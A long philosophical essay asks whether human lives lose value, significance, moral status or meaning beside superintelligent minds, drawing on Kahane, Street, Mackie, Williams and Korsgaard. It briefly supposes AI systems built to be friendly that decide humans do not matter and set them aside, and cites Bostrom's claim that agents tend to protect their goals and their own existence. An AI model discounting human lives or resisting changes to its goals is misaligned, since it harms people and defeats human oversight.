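# Whether human lives matter less beside superintelligence, and whether human values should bind future minds

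## What stronger minds are supposed to take away from human lives

Philosophers and theologians have long asked what human beings are worth beside minds greater than their own, whether gods, angels, extraterrestrials, enhanced humans or machines. The simplest version of the worry is that if some minds surpass humans in everything, human lives are worth less. The term "stronger minds" here means any agents far more powerful and capable than human beings.

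A superintelligence is one kind of stronger mind, an artificial one that far exceeds humans in nearly every intellectual task. *What might superintelligences value?* (Oxford University Press, 2015) describes superintelligences more roughly, as creatures as far above the smartest human as that human is above a worm. Both descriptions cover what such a mind can do, but not whether it feels anything or whether its existence takes anything away from the people who live beside it.

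### An old worry with a new object

The worry is much older than computers. Epicurus, Lucretius, Giordano Bruno and Kepler were confident that the universe teems with life, and Kant was willing to bet everything he had on intelligent life on other planets. The Oxford philosopher Guy Kahane collects these examples in *Our Cosmic Insignificance* (2013). He also argues that if God exists, human value is negligible next to God's perfect goodness, with angels probably somewhere in between, even though many people assume that only God could make human beings important.

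In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the modern use of the word "robot", a factory manager promises that his robots will free everybody from poverty and degrading labour. His engineer replies that there was something good in service. Harvey Lederman, a philosopher at the University of Texas at Austin, retells the scene in his 2025 essay *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life* because he shares some of the engineer's unease. Since ChatGPT's release two and a half years earlier, he had suffered what he calls fits of dread at the prospect that everyone will someday lose their job. He asks whether automating work means an irreparable loss of value in human life. He says that the core of his dread would be the same whether humans became redundant in two years, in twenty or in two hundred.

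Bill Gates, as Lederman reports, has also wondered what purpose humans would have if they solved problems like hunger and disease. Douglas Hofstadter, the computer scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, fears that even a gentle superintelligence would be as incomprehensible to humans as humans are to cockroaches. The current edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life* mentions dealing with a hypothetical superintelligence, citing a 2024 work by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

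These people fear different losses. Gates asks about purpose. Hofstadter's cockroach comparison is about comprehension, and Lederman takes it further. He can feel part of humanity's joint projects now because he understands enough of them, but he could not feel part of projects as alien to him as human ones are to a roach. Oxford University Press describes a harsher possibility, in which superintelligences that people designed to be friendly one day realise that humans do not matter at all and reluctantly set them aside.

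The difference affects what would count as reassurance. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has suggested that hunter-gatherers might have thought life without hunting would be meaningless and a well-fed technological society would have no purpose. If he is right that people find new purposes when they lose old ones, that partly answers Gates, but it doesn't answer someone who fears that a stronger mind could set humans aside.

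### Four ways to be worth less

"Worth less" can mean at least four things.

The claim that human lives matter less can mean that they have less final value. A thing has final value if it is good for its own sake, not as a means to something else. Final value is intrinsic if it depends only on the thing's own properties, not on its surroundings.

Most philosophers used to treat intrinsic value and final value as one idea. Christine Korsgaard's *Two distinctions in goodness* (1983) separates them, contrasting intrinsic value with extrinsic value and final value with instrumental value. *A Distinction in Value*, by Wlodek Rabinowicz and Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), gives the example of a dress that people value because Princess Diana owned it. An admirer can value the dress for its own sake, without wanting it for any purpose, but she does so because of its connection to Diana.

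Rarity is another relation of this kind. If human minds have part of their final value because there are few minds like them, new minds could reduce that value without changing anything in any human being. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen leave open whether rarity makes a thing more valuable. If it does not, and the value of a human life is wholly intrinsic, the arrival of other minds cannot change that value.

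"Worth less" can also mean less significant. On Kahane's account, a thing's significance is how much attention it deserves given everything else of value in view, so its significance can fall while its value stays the same. As his short essay *Anybody Out There?* illustrates, if Elizabethan drama had produced several authors as great as Shakespeare, the loss of an early copy of *Hamlet* would matter less, though *Hamlet* itself would be no less wonderful.

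Lower moral status is a different kind of loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* defines a being as having moral status if and only if others have moral reasons, for that being's own sake, to treat it in certain ways. An animal has moral status, for instance, if there is some moral reason to avoid its suffering for the animal's own sake, whatever the consequences for others.

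Moral status may also come in degrees. Dick Timmer, a philosopher at TU Dortmund, says that one being can have more of it than another either because there is weightier reason to protect its morally significant rights and interests, or because a wider range of its rights and interests counts as morally significant. The claim that a superintelligence would outrank a human is therefore ambiguous until its defender says which is meant. Of the four losses, this one has the most direct practical consequences, because status affects what others may do to a person.

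Finally, a life can lose meaning. Meaning in life is what makes a particular life purposeful or worthy of esteem, as distinct from pleasant or morally good. A comfortable and blameless life might have very little of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many in the field treat "importance" and "significance" as synonyms of "meaningfulness". It is better to keep the words apart here, because a man who spends his life looking after a disabled brother may lead a deeply meaningful life that has almost no significance beyond his street.

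### Power and value

With the four senses in hand it is easier to see how the worry is put together. Spelled out, it looks something like this:

1. Stronger minds can do everything that humans can do, and do it better.
2. Whatever can do more matters more.
3. When something comes to exist that matters more than humans, human lives matter less than they did before.
4. So, if stronger minds come to exist, human lives matter less than they did before.

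The opening line only describes the minds in question, so there is little point in disputing it. The substantive claims are in the two premises that follow. "Matters" can take any of the four senses, but the argument has to use the same one throughout to avoid equivocating.

People can easily accept the premise that whatever can do more matters more without noticing, because they admire ability and readily treat admiration as a measure of worth. The best-known protest against this premise concerns size. In 1925 the philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey read a paper to the Apostles, a Cambridge University discussion society. He said that the vastness of the heavens did not make him feel humble: "The stars may be large, but they cannot think or love" (reprinted in Mellor 1995, *F. P. Ramsey*). Those qualities impressed him far more than size did, and he took no credit for weighing nearly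 seventeen stone (about 108 kilograms).

Power, like size, does not by itself make something matter more. A star releases more energy in a second than human beings have ever used, yet nobody concludes that the star matters more than we do. Kahane similarly says that a supernova, however immense and however far its effects reach, has no significance unless it makes a difference to something of value.

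Bertrand Russell did not share Ramsey's feeling. In *My Philosophical Development* (1959), he quotes the passage and replies that there is no arguing about feelings, but that he is happier thinking about the nebula in Andromeda than about Genghis Khan. He believes that life and experience have little *causal* importance from a cosmic point of view, and Ramsey could have agreed. Neither that belief nor Russell's preference for thinking about nebulae gives a reason to think that a galaxy is worth more than a person. Elsewhere, in a remark that Kahane quotes, Russell denied that there was any reason to worship mere size, and observed that Newton was much smaller than a hippopotamus.

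Still, Ramsey's remark is less comforting about stronger minds than about stars. Unlike a star, a superintelligence can presumably think, at least in some sense, and for all anyone knows some future mind might also love. Someone defending the argument can therefore replace its premise with the claim that whatever has more of the qualities that make humans valuable matters more than humans do. This claim is more respectable, but it needs support that the original did not seem to need.

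The stronger minds must have the qualities in question, and great capability does not guarantee that they do. Oxford University Press points out that a machine could be superintelligent in practice, meaning extremely efficient at bending its environment to its desires, without any rational sophistication. Shannon Vallor, who holds a chair in the ethics of data and AI at Edinburgh, makes a related objection in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*. She argues that the rhetoric of "superhuman" AI implicitly erases what is most important about being human.

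The argument also depends on the claim that having more of a valuable quality makes its bearer more valuable, which is not obvious either. If one sister is brilliant and the other is slower, few people would conclude that the brilliant sister's life is worth more for its own sake, and even fewer that her pain counts for more.

The premise that human lives would matter less than *before* raises a separate difficulty. Human lives could rank below a newcomer's without losing any worth, just as a person does not shrink when a taller neighbour moves in. Some kinds of worth may behave like a rank, so that one being's gain is another's loss, and significance is the obvious candidate. But the claim that human lives would lose final value, moral status or meaning needs its own argument.

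### The valley doctor

An imagined case helps to distinguish the four losses. A doctor in a remote mountain valley is the only physician for a few hundred people, and snow closes the road to the hospital for part of every winter. She has delivered most of the children in the valley's school. Then stronger minds arrive that heal better than she does. They catch tumours she would have missed, answer at three in the morning, and never lose patience with the old. Her neighbours stop coming to her surgery, and they live longer as a result. Nobody drives her out, and her neighbours still greet her in the street.

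Lederman counts doctors among the people whose own lives go well through service, by which he means work that meets the significant needs and wants of others. So it would be odd to tell her that nothing has happened. What exactly has she lost, though? One can ask:

- Is her life less valuable for its own sake than it was the year before?
- Do she and her work deserve less attention, now that so much else of value is in view?
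- Suppose that a fire threatens both her and one of the newcomers, and that her neighbours can save only one of them. Do her interests count for less than they would against those of another human?
- Does her life have less meaning from now on, and do the thirty years behind her keep the meaning they had?

These four questions can have different answers. She might keep her full moral status but lose much of what gave her days purpose, or she might find her work as meaningful as ever even though it deserves hardly any notice on the scale of the universe.

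The story also combines two events: stronger minds exist, and they take over her work. They could instead exist only on the far side of the galaxy and never reach the valley, so that her patients would still need her. If she would lose something even then, the mere existence of greater minds is enough to lower the worth of a human life. If she would lose nothing until they reached the valley, her problem is displacement, which a human specialist who travelled there by helicopter could also have caused.

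### Three senses of "observer-independent"

The doctor might console herself that her life's worth doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of it, however clever they are. Such worth is observer-independent, a phrase with three senses that people often confuse. The pain of a patient she treated one night ten years ago illustrates them.

- Source: does value need a valuer? The badness of the pain is independent in source if it does not come from the attitudes of anyone, actual or idealised.
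- Form: must whatever is good or bad be good or bad *for* someone? The badness is independent in form if the pain made the world worse, and not merely worse for the patient.
- Scope: from how wide a view does one assess it? The badness is independent in scope if it still counts from the cosmic standpoint, an assessment that takes in everything of value everywhere.

Someone can hold that all value comes from the attitudes of valuers and still ask how human lives compare with everything else there is. Kahane defends this position, and thinks the philosopher Bernard Williams dismissed worries about cosmic importance only because he mistook this question of comparison for a question about where value comes from.

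We need the same care when we imagine a superintelligence looking down on the valley and thinking little of the doctor. Seeing more than she does would not make its opinion correct or her life worth less. Its opinion could lower her worth only if worth comes from the attitudes of valuers and the superintelligence's attitudes are among those that determine it.

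## Whether value needs someone who values

Whether worth comes from anyone's attitudes is an ancient question. In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Sharon Street (2006) asks much the same question about everyone: do we value things because they are valuable, or are they valuable because we value them? If the gods' love makes things pious, a mortal who disagrees with them is wrong, but otherwise their love is at best a sign of piety, and the mortal may have noticed something they missed.

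### Accounts of where value comes from

Most answers are versions of one of these:

- Simple subjectivism: a thing is valuable if and only if I value it, where "I" is whoever makes the judgement.
- Idealised subjectivism: a thing is valuable if and only if I would value it if I knew all the relevant facts and my attitudes were coherent.
- Realism: at least some things are valuable whatever anyone's attitudes to them are, or would be on reflection.

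Simple subjectivism leaves almost no room for mistakes about what is valuable. Suppose a Roman loved wine sweetened with syrup from a lead pan and didn't know it was poisoning him. On this view, he would be right that the wine was worth drinking, just because he loved it. Idealised subjectivists look instead at what he would value if he knew about the lead.

These subjectivist accounts idealise the valuer in different ways. David Lewis, in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), held roughly that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it once we had imagined it as fully as possible. On Peter Railton's account, a person's own good is what a fully informed version of her, free of errors in reasoning, would want her to want in her actual situation. (Railton is a realist about ethics more broadly, so "subjectivist" fits only this part of his work.) On the view Street uses as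 her example, something is a reason for a person to act if that person would judge it to be one in reflective equilibrium, meaning after she had tested her judgements against one another until they fitted together. A man who thinks that being an outsider is a reason to treat someone worse is mistaken if that judgement would not survive the test, however sure he feels now.

Philosophers call views like this last one constructivist. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* describes constructivism, most broadly, as the view that facts about what we believe, desire or choose, rather than any prior, independent normative reality, determine whether our judgements about what to do are correct.

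Realists can agree that whether a person is morally depraved depends partly on what he values. As Street points out, Hitler would not have been depraved if he had valued peace and human rights. But realists think that, given what he did value, he was depraved whatever he or anyone else thought about it.

In *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), Roderick Firth proposed that calling an act right means that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. Such an observer knows every non-moral fact, can imagine all of them vividly, is impartial, dispassionate and consistent, and is otherwise a normal person. The theory resembles realism because everyone who asks whether an act is right gets the same answer, and because no ideal observer has to exist, just as a glass can be fragile though nobody ever drops it. It is not quite realism, however, because it still defines rightness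 by an observer's response.

### A consistent Caligula

Allan Gibbard imagined a perfectly consistent Caligula whose only aim is to make other people suffer. Philosophers call such characters ideally coherent eccentrics. John Rawls imagined a milder one, who spends his life counting blades of grass.

Simple subjectivism implies that torture is valuable when Caligula is the one judging. Idealising his attitudes does not change this, because he already knows the facts and his values are coherent. Humean constructivism holds that a person's reasons depend on whatever values she happens to start with, and its defenders accept that this Caligula has reason to torture people for fun.

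This is a little less alarming than it sounds, because it doesn't follow that anyone else has reason to let Caligula do it. His victims value their own lives, so on the same account they have excellent reasons to stop him. But they can't say, as a realist can, that he is mistaken about what he has reason to do. On Firth's theory his acts are also wrong, since an impartial observer would almost certainly not side with him, though nothing in the theory makes Caligula care how the observer would react.

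How much the eccentrics prove depends partly on whether anyone can really imagine them. Derek Parfit invented a hedonist who cares about his pleasures and pains in the normal way, except those that will happen on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational. In a later paper, Street defended him, arguing that he looks much less irrational once one fills in the details. If his indifference lasts through Tuesday, he may be as detached from his pain as a Buddhist monk is from the heat of burning coals.

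*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) objects that someone so detached is not really suffering on Tuesdays, so his case tests nothing. The essay has him choose between intense suffering on Tuesday and moderate suffering on Wednesday, both produced by an experience machine. In the Tuesday session, the machine might convince him that it is Wednesday so that he cannot detach himself. If he chooses Wednesday, he was never indifferent to Tuesday suffering, and if he chooses Tuesday, he seems as irrational as Parfit said.

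A subjectivist can reply that calling the man "irrational" only expresses how we feel about pain, and that he has made no error. That reply may be good enough for the Tuesday case, which harms nobody else, but it is less satisfying in the case of Caligula.

### An animal that nobody saw die

Kahane argues against philosophers who trace all value to human attitudes. He describes a prehistoric mammal that dies slowly and in agony before any humans exist, and whose death nobody will ever know about. These philosophers seem to have to say that its agony was bad because of attitudes that people formed millions of years later, which is very odd.

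Subjectivists have a better answer than that, because the animal itself was a valuer. Street argues for this by considering two accounts of what pain is. On the first, pain is a sensation that one could have without minding it. A patient with a broken leg could then take a miracle drug and come to enjoy the sensation. It would be strange to insist that the sensation still gives him a reason to stop it, though he has other reasons to let the leg heal. On the second, pain is by definition a sensation that the creature having it is inclined to treat as a reason to make it stop, so its badness depends on the creature's own attitude.

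This argument may not be much of a problem for a realist. She can agree that nothing is pain unless it hurts, and that hurting involves wanting it to stop. She only needs to claim that whether pain is bad does not depend on anyone's *judgement* that it is bad. The dispute then depends partly on whether an animal's raw aversion should count as one of the "evaluative attitudes" that realists say value does not depend on. Street's definition of realism is strict enough to count it.

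If I am the one judging, simple subjectivism implies that the animal's agony was bad if I disvalue it, and I can disvalue agony wherever it occurs without having heard of each case. An idealised subjectivist adds that I might disvalue it more if I knew what it was like. Firth's observer knows about every death, including this one, and presumably recoils from it. So the agony can count as bad on all of these accounts, though for different reasons, and a subjectivist who cares nothing for animals could decline to call it bad.

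Street writes, "Before life began, nothing was valuable." A realist could hold instead that a lifeless planet had some value even if no creature would ever see it.

### Attitudes here, value elsewhere

Value can come from human attitudes and still apply beyond Earth. Kahane says people often confuse antirealism, the denial that value is independent of attitudes, with relativism, the view that value holds only locally. Someone who denies that numbers exist independently of minds can still calculate the age of the universe. Likewise, antirealists about value are not making a mistake when they find the stars beautiful.

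An attitude held in one place can be about things anywhere else. A woman who hates cruelty can hate it in Nero's Rome and on planets she will never hear of. If her hatred makes "cruelty is bad" true when she says it, the sentence is true of the cruelty on those planets too.

Simple subjectivism is relativist in that it makes the truth of a judgement depend on who makes it, so two people can both be right when one calls bullfighting worthwhile and the other calls it worthless. But it doesn't make the truth depend on where or when the thing being judged happens. The conclusion that slavery was fine in Rome requires the further premise that Roman attitudes settle the value of whatever happens in Rome, and a subjectivist can reject that premise. And if all people would agree about slavery once they were informed and coherent, an idealised subjectivist will hold that its value is the same in every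 culture, and that cultures differ only in how close their attitudes are to the ones they would hold if informed and coherent.

### Mackie's error theory

J. L. Mackie accepted part of what subjectivists say, that there are no objective values, and drew a bleaker conclusion from it. His argument in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977) runs roughly as follows:

1. When people make moral claims, they claim that something is good or wrong objectively, with an authority over action that owes nothing to anybody's attitudes.
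2. Nothing has that kind of authority.
3. So moral claims of this kind are false.

Nicholas Smyth, in *The inevitability of inauthenticity*, puts the opening claim in terms of experience. He says that morality seems to presuppose things with an objective "to-be-doneness", and that if we have no reason to believe in such things, the presupposition fails on a massive scale. Mackie denied that they exist, mainly because they would be utterly unlike anything else in the universe, and because he thought differences in people's ways of life explain their moral disagreements better than differences in how well they perceive objective values.

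If one extends the argument from morality to value in general, the claim that human lives are valuable would be false, but so would the claim that a stronger mind's life is worth more than a human's. Both claims would have been false before that mind existed.

Many subjectivists reply that nothing we care about needed objective backing. The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare imagined two worlds, one with objective values and one in which somebody has annihilated those values. People in both worlds go on caring about the same things, so Hare asked what the difference was. Mackie thought there was one, because only in the first world does anything back up people's concerns. Bernard Williams was closer to Hare. He held that if the idea of absolute importance is an illusion, our own point of view is the only one from which our activities can matter.

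Kahane thinks that both sides assume, without argument, a premise about what "valuable" means. If it means being an object of our concern, then Williams may be right that objective value makes no difference. Mackie's conclusion follows from the absence of objective value if "valuable" means objectively valuable, even if people care a great deal. We can't infer which meaning is right from the absence of objective value. Kahane also observes that if nothing matters, then that fact doesn't matter either, so nihilism is a poor reason for despair.

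The reply that we never needed the backing is therefore coherent, but it may be psychologically troubling. On Smyth's reading, Williams had a worry separate from Mackie's. When someone steps back from her loyalty to a friend and tries to justify it to a person who does not share it, she can show that such loyalty serves other values. She cannot show directly that this friend deserves it, though that is how the loyalty feels to her. Smyth borrows an example from Edward Craig, in which people enthrone a king to protect them from early death and he then orders them into battle. If their loyalty is only a belief that the king keeps them safe, they will walk away, and then he cannot keep anyone safe. Smyth argues that this sort of alienation would trouble reflective people even if philosophers proved that moral facts exist, so the problem comes from reflection and realists face it too.

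### Street's evolutionary challenge

Mackie argued that objective values would be strange. Street asks how we could have come to know about them if they existed.

Street's argument starts from biology. A creature that treated danger as a reason to approach, or kinship as a reason to attack, would leave few descendants. Natural selection therefore favoured creatures inclined to protect themselves and their young and to return favours, and these inclinations shaped the judgements people later put into words. If we had evolved more like lions, she suggests, males would often feel that the situation demanded killing another male's offspring, and the mothers would not hold it against them. She admits that the evolutionary story is speculative, and says her conclusion depends on its being roughly right.

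A realist has to say how this history relates to the truths about value he believes in. If he says there is no relation, then selection has pushed our values around as wind and tide push a boat whose crew want to reach Bermuda. The crew might arrive, but only by luck, and most of our value judgements are likewise probably mistaken. Street argues that reflection can't correct them, because we can only test value judgements against other value judgements, and selection has contaminated all of them.

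The alternative is to say that selection favoured ancestors who could perceive what was truly valuable, because perceiving it helped them survive. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and thinks a simpler one is better. On the simpler one, judging that one has reason to feed one's children was useful because it led people to feed them, much as a reflex is useful because it pulls a hand off a hot surface. This explanation does not require the judgement to be true. In her view, antirealists avoid the dilemma because they hold that truths about value depend on the attitudes that evolution and everything else have given us, once we have tested those attitudes against each other.

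In *Darwin and moral realism*, Knut Olav Skarsaune (2011) answers the dilemma on the realists' behalf. He argues that realists can accept one horn if a certain normative claim is true and the other if it is false. Either way, the dilemma does not add to the worries about moral knowledge that they already had.

The claim that pain is bad illustrates this kind of reasoning. If pain is bad, evolution gave us a true belief when it made us hate pain, even though the belief spread for reasons unrelated to its truth. If pain isn't bad, a realist should admit that we are deeply wrong about value.

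We can't tell which case is ours without relying on the values that Street has put in doubt, as critics can point out, but we also can't check our eyesight without using our eyes. And a realist doesn't have to treat every possible system of values as equally likely to be true. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) sets out another common response, that if the argument refutes realism about reasons for action, it also refutes realism about reasons for *belief*, a conclusion many philosophers find absurd. Street says she thinks the dilemma does extend to reasons for belief, though she doesn't pursue it.

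She has shown that realists must take on trust that a process not guided by value left us with roughly the right values, but this does not seem to refute realism.

### When a stronger mind judges human lives worthless

Suppose the newcomers in the valley learn everything about the doctor and her neighbours and conclude that human lives are worthless.

If simple subjectivism is true, minds that don't value human lives are right when they say that those lives aren't valuable. A doctor who does value human lives is equally right when she says that they are. The minds' judgment applies only to those who share it. She has good reason to fear them, because they may act on their judgment, but that doesn't give her a reason to agree with it.

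Under idealised subjectivism, what counts for the doctor is what *she* would value if she were informed and coherent. The newcomers may be very good at predicting this and may know facts that would change her mind. But their predictions don't determine what counts for her, just as an accountant may be the best authority on a client's finances but doesn't make her bankrupt by telling her that she is. Whether people should defer to such advisers in practice is a separate question.

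In Firth's theory, an ideal observer must know all the facts, be impartial, and otherwise be a normal person. A superintelligence would be much closer than any human to meeting the first requirement, but one with no concern for humans may well fail the other two. If we drop the requirement of normality to include such minds, different ideal observers may react differently, so no single reaction would define what is right.

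Under idealised subjectivism, the newcomers' verdict would have more force if all minds would value the same things once they were informed and coherent. The doctor would then reach the same verdict if she were informed and coherent, so it would bind her even if it went against human lives.

Kantian constructivists think that all rational beings must agree on at least some moral questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) says that constructivism is appealing because it promises to explain how normative truths can be objective and independent of our actual judgements, yet still have authority over us. Christine Korsgaard tries to provide this explanation by arguing that our present values already commit us to valuing humanity, by which she means the capacity to choose one's own ends. If her argument holds for every rational being, a superintelligence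 that values anything at all should value humanity too, and if it judged human lives worthless, it would have misunderstood its own commitments. Humean constructivists doubt that consistency alone commits every rational being to valuing humanity, and point to Caligula, whose cruel values seem to contain no contradiction.

Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives a different reason to doubt convergence. His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, which can serve any goal, including counting the grains of sand on Boracay. Thoughtful people often come to agree, but this is weak evidence of convergence among all intelligent minds because, as Bostrom warns, human minds form a tight cluster in the space of possible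 minds, where even Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill are close neighbours.

More thinking might not lead very different minds to the same values either. Bostrom argues that an agent usually has reason to protect its final goals from change, since it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. He expects agents with very different final goals to share some intermediate ones, such as staying in existence. But two minds can both want to survive, one to count sand and the other to heal people, without agreeing about what is valuable.

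The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, but the stronger minds people actually meet could be more like us. Bostrom mentions that a digital mind copied from a human brain might inherit its original's motives. If such minds agreed with us that human lives are valuable, the agreement would be welcome, but their human origin would explain it, so it would be weak evidence about what all informed minds must value.

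If realism is correct, the newcomers' verdict is true or false, and their intelligence is at most evidence that it is true. A mind that knows more facts can correct many human mistakes about value, because many of them rest on factual mistakes. Yet Bostrom points out that an agent could be superb at planning and still lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp objective moral facts, even if such facts exist and anyone who fully grasps them must act on them.

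Street's challenge also applies to superintelligent minds. She says one could construct the same dilemma from *any* sufficiently extensive causal influence on our values, so a realist who worries about what natural selection did to human judgement should also ask what shaped the judgement of these minds. If the process rewarded them for something other than seeing value correctly, then even if they are much better at mathematics, their confidence about value deserves no more trust than ours.

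Even a true verdict might not settle what the doctor should do. In one of Street's scenarios, two communities use their evaluative words differently. The Oxford philosopher Timothy Williamson replies that both may still be stating truths that hold independently of anyone's mind. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) grants this, since realism of that sort is easy to secure, but argues that the underlying problem is deciding how to act. The newcomers might have a word close to our "valuable" and truly say that human lives lack the property it refers to, while the doctor truly says that human lives are valuable in our sense. She would still have to decide which of these properties to care about.

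## Whether anything can matter without mattering to someone

The valley doctor's life is good for her and has been good for her patients. If it is also simply good, its end would be a loss beyond what she and the people who love her would lose. In *Good‐For and Good‐Simpliciter*, Abma describes two ideas of final value. On one, a thing with final value benefits someone. On the other, it has impersonal value, which means it is good whether or not it is good for anyone. Both kinds of value might exist.

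Someone who says that superintelligences would matter more than humans presumably means that they would matter more in a sense that doesn't depend on mattering to anyone, not just that they would matter more to themselves or to the company that built them. If nothing can matter in that sense, the claim is false or perhaps even meaningless.

### Form and source

Whether anything can matter without mattering to someone is a different question from whether value comes from attitudes, though the wording makes the two easy to confuse. A realist can hold that everything good is good for someone. She might think that pain is bad for whoever feels it, whatever anyone's attitudes are, and that a universe without creatures would contain nothing good or bad.

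A subjectivist can hold that something has value even if it benefits no one. Suppose a woman learns of a sealed cave full of crystals and leaves money in her will to keep it closed. She doesn't think this will benefit anyone, including her. She just wants the crystals to stay as they are. On a subjective account, the cave's value comes from her attitude, but she values the cave itself, not anybody's enjoyment of it.

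"Mattering to" is also ambiguous. Kahane distinguishes what is important *for* us, because it affects our good, from what is actually important *to* us. A cat with early kidney disease and no symptoms doesn't care about its kidneys, but their condition matters a great deal for its health. So the view that all value is value for someone doesn't imply that anyone notices it.

### Williams on the cosmic point of view

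In *The Human Prejudice*, Bernard Williams argues that humans are neither important nor unimportant to the universe. He starts with the Renaissance, when Petrarch and his followers celebrated human dignity, while Luther thought that humans were wretched and fallen. They all assumed that humans had some definite importance in the scheme of things. Williams says that people who look at the night sky and decide that humans count for almost nothing share this assumption, because they still think there is a cosmic scale and place humans very low on it.

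Williams thinks there is no cosmic point of view, and that without one there is no test of cosmic significance for human activities to pass or fail. Those activities can still be important from the human point of view, which is the one from which people ask whether they matter.

Williams does little to defend the claim that there is no cosmic point of view. He treats absolute importance as a leftover from the belief that God took a special interest in human beings, and expects the idea to disappear with that belief. Kahane objects that it is implausible that God's non-existence alone rules out objective value. Many atheists are realists about value, and Williams's argument gives them little reason to change their minds.

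Some people who think it a prejudice to favour humans over other animals suspect that anyone who does so must believe humans are more important in absolute terms. Williams replies that the preference need only express the fact that humans are more important *to us*. Similarly, a father who watches his own daughter throughout the school play isn't claiming that she is the best actor on the stage.

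Others object that "because she's human" is no better a reason than "because he's white". Williams answers that racists seldom appealed to race alone. When they had to justify themselves, they made false claims about intelligence or character. "It's a human being" seems to work as a reason without such support. When we hear that people are in a burning building, we send help without asking whether they are rational or self-aware. Williams grants that, despite this difference, the preference for humans could still be a prejudice.

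Peter Singer, a utilitarian philosopher best known for his defence of animals, would judge how serious it is to kill something by properties like self-awareness, not by its species. Williams asks why those properties should matter but being human should not. If they matter because we value them, he argues, we value humanity too. If it is better for the universe to contain them, we are again assuming absolute importance, and imagining that the universe favours our own best features.

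Singer answers that suffering is what ultimately matters, and like many utilitarians he is willing to appeal to an impartial observer who takes all of it into account, a relative of Firth's ideal observer. Williams thinks that taking on every creature's suffering at once, even for a few seconds, would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone who let it guide her actions would annihilate the planet if she could. His objection applies to an observer who registers only suffering, the simple version he chose to discuss, but an observer who also took in every creature's pleasures might well leave the planet alone.

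The bioethicist Julian Savulescu has replied that critics of the human prejudice can appeal directly to the badness of suffering, without assuming a cosmic order. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams against him. On Grau's reading, Williams has no real quarrel with someone who happens to value sentience and not humanity as such, but would point out that her values have no firmer foundation than his own. If Savulescu means that suffering gives people reasons whatever they care about, he is relying on a kind of reason that Williams rejected in other work. The dispute then returns to the source of value, and someone who accepts such reasons can reject Williams's conclusion.

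Besides the human point of view, Williams allows for that of other creatures whose opinion of us we could respect, like the benevolent aliens he imagines at the end of his essay. If stronger minds arrived, there would be at least two points of view on the doctor's life. On Williams's account, there would be no cosmic point of view to settle which was right.

### Korsgaard's tethered value

Christine Korsgaard reaches a similar conclusion from a theory of what goodness is. In *Fellow Creatures* (2018), she argues that all value is "tethered". Her *Précis of Fellow Creatures* (2022) explains this to mean that everything good must be good for someone and everything important must be important to someone. In a review of the book, Saunders gives the examples of coffee, which matters because it matters to humans, and acorns, which matter because they matter to squirrels.

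Korsgaard's theory begins with Aristotle. A whetstone is good for a knife because it helps the knife do its job of cutting. An organism's job is to keep itself and its kind going, so food and water are good for it in much the same way. But animals, unlike knives, also make what is good for them the end of their actions, which is why, in Korsgaard's view, final goods came into the world when animals evolved. She holds that only beings with conscious selves have a final good, so rain is good for a fern only in the way that sharpening is good for a knife.

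Korsgaard (2025) still uses the word "good" on its own. In *Selections from The Natural History of the Good*, she says that to call an end just plain good is to judge that it is worth realising or promoting, at least by some right action. Everything that is good in this way is good for someone, but many things are good for someone without being worth promoting. For example, a steady aim is good for a man who hopes to make his living as an assassin, but that doesn't make it worth helping him develop one.

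Tethered value is therefore not the same as relative value. For Korsgaard, in *Animal Selves and the Good*, something is good absolutely if it is good from every point of view, so that everyone who can think about value must acknowledge it. Its goodness still depends on the creature it is good for. With that definition, her case against ranking kinds of creature goes roughly like this:

1. Whatever is important is important to some creature.
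2. So one kind of creature is more important absolutely only if its good matters more from every creature's point of view.
3. From a squirrel's point of view, the good of humans does not matter more than the good of squirrels.
4. So humans are not more important than squirrels absolutely.

The third step could fail if the whole world existed for the sake of human good and everything in it strove towards that good. Korsgaard thinks the view that humans matter more comes from this old religious picture. Because the picture is logically possible, she says only that the view makes *almost* no sense.

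Korsgaard is writing about animals, but her argument extends to superintelligence if we put stronger minds in the place of humans and humans in the place of squirrels. Stronger minds would be more important than us absolutely only if their good mattered more even from our point of view. Being cleverer or more powerful wouldn't make it matter more to us, just as our cleverness doesn't make our good matter more to squirrels. The newcomers in the valley could matter more to themselves than the doctor does, and she could matter more to herself and her neighbours, but there would be no further fact about who is more important, full stop.

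Korsgaard comes closest to this in a note about God. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski asked her whether it would make a difference if humans were more important to God. Korsgaard answers that being more important to God would not make humans more important absolutely, unless someone could explain what connects God with absoluteness. If God's preference isn't enough, a superintelligence's preference for its own kind surely isn't either.

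We may be in a slightly weaker position than the squirrels, however, because we can decide, as they can't, that another's good matters more than our own. People sometimes put a god, a nation or a child above themselves. If everyone came to feel this way about the newcomers, the third step would look weaker. Korsgaard could reply that the newcomers' good would have to be what is actually best for us, and people can be wrong about that.

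Korsgaard, in *On the Value of People and Animals*, gives another reason for refusing to rank creatures. She thinks utilitarians treat people and animals as receptacles, valuable only because their lives contain pleasure or satisfied desires. For Kant, pleasure matters because it matters to someone who matters. Korsgaard extends this to every creature for whom things can go well or badly, and argues that the value each has is non-comparative, so none can have more of it than another. If so, a stronger mind couldn't have more of it than the doctor. Theunissen, in *The Value of Humanity*, explains even the value of human beings as a case of being good for someone, most fundamentally for ourselves. If she is right, the doctor would have value even without patients.

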